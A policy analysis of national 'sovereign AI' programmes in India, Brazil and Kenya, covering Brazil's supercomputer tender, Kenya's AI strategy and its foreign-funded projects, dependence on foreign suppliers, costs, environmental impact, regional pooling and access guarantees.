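Before the election, The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026) warned that the next president could undo the project. Lula trailed Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, who had promised closer ties with Donald Trump, after the first round. He won the run-off on 25 October with 51.75 per cent of the valid votes (Jornal de Brasília, *De virada, Lula supera Flávio Bolsonaro e é reeleito presidente do Brasil*, 2026). Bolsonaro refused to recognise the result and said he would contest it (Pérez Bella, *Lula da Silva gana las elecciones en Brasil*, 2026).

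Lula's victory makes the plan, including its Chinese half, much more likely to survive, but FACC still suspended the tender four days after the vote. The plan also relies on R$2.90 billion that still has to come from annual budgets, and The Brazilian Report described major gains for the far right in Congress. The supercomputer is better protected because its money comes from the research fund.

Brazilian developers who want to train a model before 2028 will have to use Santos Dumont, other existing machines or rented cloud capacity. This affects projects such as SoberanIA, a Portuguese-language model that began in the north-eastern state of Piauí. Portuguese has more than 200 million speakers, and the leading foreign models already handle it well, so the language argument for a national model is weaker in Brazil than in India. The case for SoberanIA is stronger if it can give more detailed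 answers about Brazilian law and public services than foreign models do, or if agencies can run it on their own computers.

### Kenya's strategy and its price

Kenya's government published its AI strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025. Foreign donors, including the German development agency GIZ, helped write it. Its estimated cost is 152 billion shillings, about $1.18 billion. That is almost as much as the IndiaAI Mission's outlay, though Kenya's economy is about a thirtieth the size of India's.

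India's cabinet approved its outlay, though the government has released the money slowly. Kenya's figure is an estimate of what the strategy would cost, and parliament would have to approve the public share in annual budgets. Spread evenly over five years, the total would come to about 0.2 per cent of national income a year, which looks affordable but would be hard for a government with heavy debts to fund.

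An implementation roadmap followed in January 2026, with plans for data centres, a national AI computing platform and a Kenyan large language model. It aims to make Kenya a leading African centre for AI by 2030. It forecasts that the digital economy could grow from about 9 per cent of GDP in 2025 to more than 30 per cent by 2030, which is hard to believe. The computing platform and the language model are best treated as unfunded until the treasury gives them their own budgets.

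It is not clear who wrote the roadmap, which matters because it recommends what Kenya should buy. Seventeen of its pages cover optical, internet and mobile networks, and five cover the language model. Later chapters cover digital systems for seaports, railways and roads. These topics closely match what Huawei sells, and some headings contain the wide colons that Chinese keyboards produce. Neither clue proves that a Chinese supplier drafted it. Kenya's ICT ministry, which is responsible for telecoms, would have its own reasons to put networks first.

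### Who is paying in Kenya

Most of the projects with identifiable funding depend on foreigners. The largest is a $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and G42 announced in May 2024, during Kenyan President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. It would run on geothermal power from Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, and host a Microsoft cloud region for East Africa.

The companies and the government had signed only a letter of intent, and the planned 24 months of construction would begin once they signed final contracts. There is no firm public evidence that the first phase is running. Supplying the site with enough electricity would be difficult. The first phase would need about 100 megawatts, and the full site could need 1 gigawatt, roughly as much as all of Kenya's geothermal plants can generate.

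If the companies finish the data centre, Kenyan customers will get faster service and be able to keep data in the country. But it will not be sovereign AI in the sense used here, because Microsoft will control their access and will still be subject to American law. The government has more control over its national data centre at Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi. Huawei built the Konza centre with Chinese credit, for general government computing rather than for training large models.

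Language work is cheaper and has got further. Researchers at three Kenyan universities built Kencorpus, a collection of text and speech in Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya, with money from the internationally financed Lacuna Fund. Jacaranda Health, a maternal-health non-profit in Kenya, fine-tuned Meta's Llama to make a Swahili model called UlizaLlama. Kenyans can keep using their copies of both whatever a foreign government decides. But the Kenyan state led neither project, and future versions will depend on outside donors and on what Meta chooses to publish.

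### Between announcement and purchase

Brazil announced its supercomputer before settling how to buy it. For the tender, officials then had to decide how much extra to pay for local assembly, where the interim computing should be and how large a guarantee to demand. They had not settled the guarantee, which was 10 per cent of the contract value in the specification but 5 per cent in the draft contract, a difference of about R$48 million. Kenya has not yet had to settle such details because nobody has tried to turn its plan for a national computing platform into a contract, which is the main reason the plan looks tidier than Brazil's.

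How a government buys computing power also affects how many people one delay holds up. India could start with whichever suppliers were ready, so a slow one did not hold up every developer. Brazil has put the Macaíba machine into a single contract and barred companies from bidding as a consortium. That makes one firm responsible for the result, but every researcher who needs the machine has to wait until that contract is signed.

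## Do these programmes reduce dependence, and are they worth the cost?

India, Brazil and Kenya belong to a much larger group. By mid-2026 the CNAS index listed 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. India has 11, more than any other country. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) notes that ten lower- and middle-income countries joined in the first half of 2026, including Ghana, Nepal and Pakistan. Forty per cent of the countries in the index have only one project.

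Most disclosed investment is outside India, Brazil and Kenya. CNAS found that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of it, and the ten biggest spenders for about 90 per cent. Most projects also rely on foreign suppliers. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company, so American firms take part in about half of all projects. Nvidia has a 45 per cent share of infrastructure projects, and Llama is the most common base model. In a limited move away from this reliance, CNAS's count of models trained from scratch more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, to 21.

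The index has limits. CNAS adds together announced, contracted and spent money because its sources rarely separate them, and India's slow spending shows how much these can differ. The index counts a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi and a $4.2 million grant in Cape Town as one project each. It lists projects with secret suppliers as having no disclosed foreign partner. Its biggest limit is that it counts partners without measuring what would happen if they left.

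### What would stop if a supplier withdrew

One way to test whether these programmes reduce dependence is to ask what would still work at each layer of the AI stack if a foreign company or government cut the country off.

| What the country uses | Straight after a cut-off | A few years later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign model through an API | Stops | Still unavailable | A ministry that uses Claude |
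| A foreign company's cloud, even in a local building | Stops | Still unavailable | The Microsoft region planned for Kenya |
| Chips that the state or a local company owns | Keep running | Older, with few spare parts | Santos Dumont in Brazil |
| Downloaded model weights | Keep running | Usable but dated | Sarvam's models, UlizaLlama |
| Local datasets | Unaffected | Still useful | Kencorpus |

The June 2026 directive was a real example of the API case. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers who reached the Anthropic models through the major cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the order applied to the developer. A second cloud contract therefore doesn't protect a customer if both clouds resell the same model.

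Installed chips can train better models as algorithms improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a cluster that received no new hardware for three years could then train models that would have needed about 23 times its computing power at the start, provided its engineers could still read published research. It would still fall behind frontier developers, who would have the same methods and whose training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that comes to more than fortyfold over three years.

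Nobody can take back weights that a country has downloaded, but the country needs hardware that can run them. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on a system with at least 64 AI chips. India has far more than that, but Kenyan agencies would probably need a smaller model or new hardware. Governments also need to download the weights while they are still available. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, two groups of technology companies published statements defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies, since a download site or hosted service can close as easily as an API.

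CNAS is right that a country with a national data centre still depends on American technology, only at a different layer. But owning chips and weights reduces the risk, even if every chip comes from Nvidia, because the country has years to find another supplier, whereas a country that rents a model can lose it in an evening.

However, it doesn't apply to every data centre on national soil. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) argues that governments confuse the location of data with control over it, and that Huawei has found customers because of this confusion. According to the news site iAfrica's summary of a Rest of World report, some North African countries built their own data centres and then hired a company to manage them. A data centre like this belongs in the second row of the table if the company can lock the state out.

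By this test India is in the best position of the three, because Indian companies hold GPUs and have access to published model weights to run on them. Brazil has the Santos Dumont supercomputer. Brazil's planned machines would also keep running after a cut-off once they were installed, but they are subject to an American licence requirement before delivery. Kenya would keep its language data and small models but lose anything hosted by foreign providers.

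### Can developing countries afford it?

The usual objection is that these programmes are too small. The development-technology blog ICTworks compares the $690 billion that the four largest US cloud companies are expected to invest in 2026 with about $1.25 billion for the whole IndiaAI Mission. India's budget covers five years, so the companies' expected investment is more than 2,700 times India's annual average. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large frontier training run to cost over $1 billion by 2027, and conclude that frontier training is out of reach for countries starting with little capability.

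That is a good argument against trying to match OpenAI, but most sovereign AI programmes have a more modest aim, and the cost of reproducing older capabilities falls quickly. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions to reproduce in 2026. Sarvam's whole project cost less than $30 million.

Smaller models can also be better at particular jobs. CNAS gives the example of Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch. The canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and it did so better than Meta's Llama Scout. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) mentions SEA-LION, a Singaporean government model that reportedly beats leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. This is the strongest argument for national models, though it is stronger for some languages, such as Dholuo, than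 for others, such as Portuguese.

The limits of an older model are clearest in cybersecurity, where attackers may have a better one. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model is good enough for sorting logs or reviewing code, but they call it "a floor, not parity".

A harder objection is that even modest programmes compete with schools and clinics for public money. *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026), a November article for the Center for Global Development, argues that high public debt leaves little room for costly AI industrial policy, and that governments often measure its full budgetary cost badly. Sirimanne and Tesfachew, in *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, note that wages and debt service take up to 80 per cent of public spending in many developing economies. Bove (2026), in *Before AI gains materialize*, also reports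 a warning from the ratings agency Moody's that governments have to manage the spending and debt before they see the gains.

The IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget works out to about 17 cents per person a year. The figure is about $1 for Brazil's infrastructure and development budget and about $4 for the estimated cost of Kenya's strategy. India can afford its programme even if much of it fails. Kenya, which has the lowest income per person of the three, has the most expensive plan per person and has not yet found the money for it.

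Supporters answer that the spending is a kind of insurance. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which works on entrepreneurship in developing countries, warns that when a country's banking, identity and government services run on servers abroad, someone abroad can switch them off. It argues that 2,000 GPUs are far too few for Africa, since Meta alone deployed about 350,000 H100s in 2024. But that comparison undercuts the insurance argument, because the number of GPUs a country needs as a fallback for essential services doesn't depend on how many Meta owns.

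To address the shortage of money, CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* proposes that the World Bank and the IMF prioritise financing AI infrastructure, as lenders once did with ports and roads. World Bank economists are wary of the idea behind this proposal.

### The World Bank's "development trap"

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises developing countries to adapt small, cheap AI tools rather than invest in large models or big data centres. Its chapter *AI's Political Impact* warns that pursuing AI sovereignty could become a development trap. Sovereignty measures often fail to remove dependence because local data centres still rely on foreign hardware and are still exposed to foreign law. These measures also commit a government to building at home, so if it has promised a national data centre and local people oppose it, the government can't go to another country as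 a private developer could. It has to face the protests and pay for delays.

The chapter's most ambitious argument is that AI gets cheaper when everyone shares large global markets, so if each country builds its own version, costs rise for all of them and the established companies profit by selling to each one.

The CNAS figures weaken this argument. Countries mostly buy the same Nvidia chips and fine-tune the same few models, so they keep the benefits of scale but remain dependent. They would lose those benefits if they designed their own chips and trained separate large models. The more a programme relies on standard foreign technology, the less it fragments the market. Some duplication remains, since many small clusters will sit idle more often than a few large ones, as India's low GPU usage suggests.

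The World Bank accepts that sovereignty measures are rational for a government that wants to reduce dependence. It also points out that attracting foreign companies has a public cost, citing a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. It warns that countries may undercut one another with such offers. Relying on foreign providers can be expensive too, although governments lose tax revenue rather than spend from their budgets.

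### Electricity, water and people

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) modelled a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs in several countries. With inefficient cooling in a hot climate, it would draw about 2.35 megawatts. In India it would use 22.9 million litres of water a year with evaporative cooling and emit 13,795 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In Kenya, where most power is renewable, it would use 13.7 million litres and emit 1,964 tonnes. The same work in Sweden would emit 412 tonnes.

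These are rough estimates based on national averages. Under the same assumptions, all 38,231 of India's onboarded GPUs would need about 90 megawatts of power and 855 million litres of water a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 150 billion litres of water that Indian data centres used in 2024, but it could still be a serious burden on one dry district, so the choice of site matters more than the national total. In the model for the UAE, immersion cooling, which submerges the servers in a liquid, cut water use by 98 per cent.

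The comparison with Sweden is a fair argument for renting computing power abroad, but not for inviting Microsoft or Google to build locally, because their data centres would use the same grid. The 100-megawatt first phase of Microsoft's project in Kenya would draw over 40 times as much power as the modelled cluster. In a region where 600 million people lack electricity, a small public cluster is much easier to justify than a project of that size.

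Skilled people are a tighter limit. Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and say that countries starting from a small base cannot hire such a workforce at national scale. Supporters reply that engineers learn by building, and that a local project gives them a reason to stay. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, from the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies, goes further, arguing that training programmes can reinforce Africa's weak position if foreigners still own the platforms and control the data. Developing and keeping local talent may be the best long-term reason for sovereign AI, but governments have to fund it, and India has committed most of its compute subsidy to model builders rather than to researchers and students.

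### Who gains from selling sovereignty

ICTworks calls sovereign AI a sales channel for Nvidia. Yew and colleagues make the argument more carefully, comparing AI companies with the American and British oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East, whose exclusive rights over oil-producing land limited what the host states could control. They fear that technology companies will define sovereignty to suit their products. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, because oil companies came to extract a resource, while AI companies say they are providing one.

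Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that these products can increase domestic control over computing and data, but often shift dependence rather than remove it. Buyers should therefore judge them by their contract terms rather than by the "sovereign" label. For example, Brazil demanded a perpetual licence for its supercomputer's essential software, a term that would matter if the supplier cut off access.

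Governments may also gain bargaining power if they have an alternative to the foreign offer, but the evidence for this is thin. According to iAfrica, Microsoft's Kenyan project stalled after the government did not commit to the computing purchases the companies demanded. That shows a government can refuse poor terms, but Kenya has not yet got better ones. The World Bank doubts that minerals or data will give most developing countries much bargaining power, because few can process the minerals and their data is scattered across many agencies and languages.

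### Spending on adoption instead

The World Bank, Grigorian, and Sirimanne and Tesfachew would all put most of the effort into using AI. The World Bank's best example is Rori, a mathematics tutor for basic phones in Ghana, which produced nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 per student. At that price, one year's share of the cost of Kenya's strategy would pay for about 47 million students, far more than Kenya has. Rori's results may not hold across a national school system, and the World Bank stresses that AI tools often fail when moved from one country to another. Even so, a supercomputer would have to be very useful to match Rori's benefit per dollar.

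Sirimanne and Tesfachew disagree with the World Bank, though, about which models to adopt. They recommend the sophisticated frontier models that already exist, while the World Bank prefers small models that can run offline on almost any hardware. If hospitals and courts come to rely on frontier models through an API, the country has more to lose when access stops. The small models would keep working, so a government that adopts them gets much of the protection that sovereign AI is meant to provide without buying a large cluster.

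The World Bank also recommends buying from several countries and making the systems easy to swap, as India's UPI and Brazil's Pix do for payment providers. It acknowledges that parts from different countries may not work together and may come under conflicting rules.

### Running open-weight models at home

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state can buy most of the useful forms of control for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. They estimate that domestic machines for running open-weight or licensed models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions, fine-tuning a national model would cost single-digit millions, and testing models and training staff would cost tens of millions a year. These are rough estimates for states in general, and a small country could start with less.

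Domestic inference addresses a sudden cut-off more directly than the other options. It is less glamorous than training a model, which may be why governments announce it less often. Brazil's planned machine, at about $180 million, falls within the price range for domestic inference, but its main users will be researchers. A government that wants tax or health services to keep running through a cut-off would also have to reserve capacity for those services.

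### Sharing the cost with neighbours

Latam-GPT is the most developed regional model. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates about 60 institutions in 15 countries, and the training data includes more than 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Spanish and Portuguese. Sharma and Munga (2026) explain in *South-South AI Collaboration* that institutions contribute data under agreed licences and usually keep ownership of it. This gives small countries a share in a model they could not afford alone.

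*Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026) describes the model as open source, but it runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (TeleSemana, 2026) reports that Microsoft will provide $250,000 in credits until February 2027. At the prices Indian providers bid, that would rent about 16 H100s for a year. The agreement with Microsoft does not specify the terms on which others may modify or reuse the model. If access were cut off, users of the hosted version would lose it at once, but anyone who holds the weights could run them elsewhere.

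TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), on a Latin American AI index, puts about nine-tenths of the region's GPU capacity in Brazil. Pooling this capacity would therefore mostly mean other countries relying on Brazil, which some may prefer to relying on Microsoft.

South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing already serves researchers across southern Africa. The University of Cape Town is setting up a shared cluster with the $4.2 million grant and aims to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year. These projects are far smaller than the $60 billion Africa AI Fund that leaders announced in Kigali in April 2025, but they have identifiable hosts and users.

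Hilda Barasa, an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, told Rest of World that no single African country has enough work to justify building alone. She also warned that coordination is expensive and that governments are always tempted to negotiate separately. Sharma and Munga favour pooling because most African countries lack the budget and bargaining power to copy India's GPU scheme.

### Guarantees and managed interdependence

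A guarantee of access would cost the least. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and remedies. They also want these states to write continuity guarantees into the American export packages. CNAS, which wants American technology to spread, likewise urges Washington to make access more predictable. NYU DRI's *The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide* argues that most countries should finance access on good terms instead of ownership.

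But the country making the promise can break it. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Promises can also come with conditions. The UAE, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China. India's market may be large enough for it to negotiate good terms, but Kenya would do better negotiating as part of a group.

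Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a layered strategy of access guarantees, domestic inference, open-weight fallbacks, regional pooling, skills training and basic cybersecurity, which they call managed interdependence. They think it offers poorer states more protection per pound than training models. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) reaches a similar position from Brazil. Because most countries cannot be self-sufficient, Belli treats sovereignty as a capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI.

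A government that has done nothing can also call its dependence managed. As a check, Woodward and Rogoyski propose that organisations with critical services regularly practise switching from the foreign API to a model on domestic machines. A ministry could do this for a day and see which services failed. This would cost far less than a supercomputer and give the ministry a much better idea of how much computing power it needs to buy.
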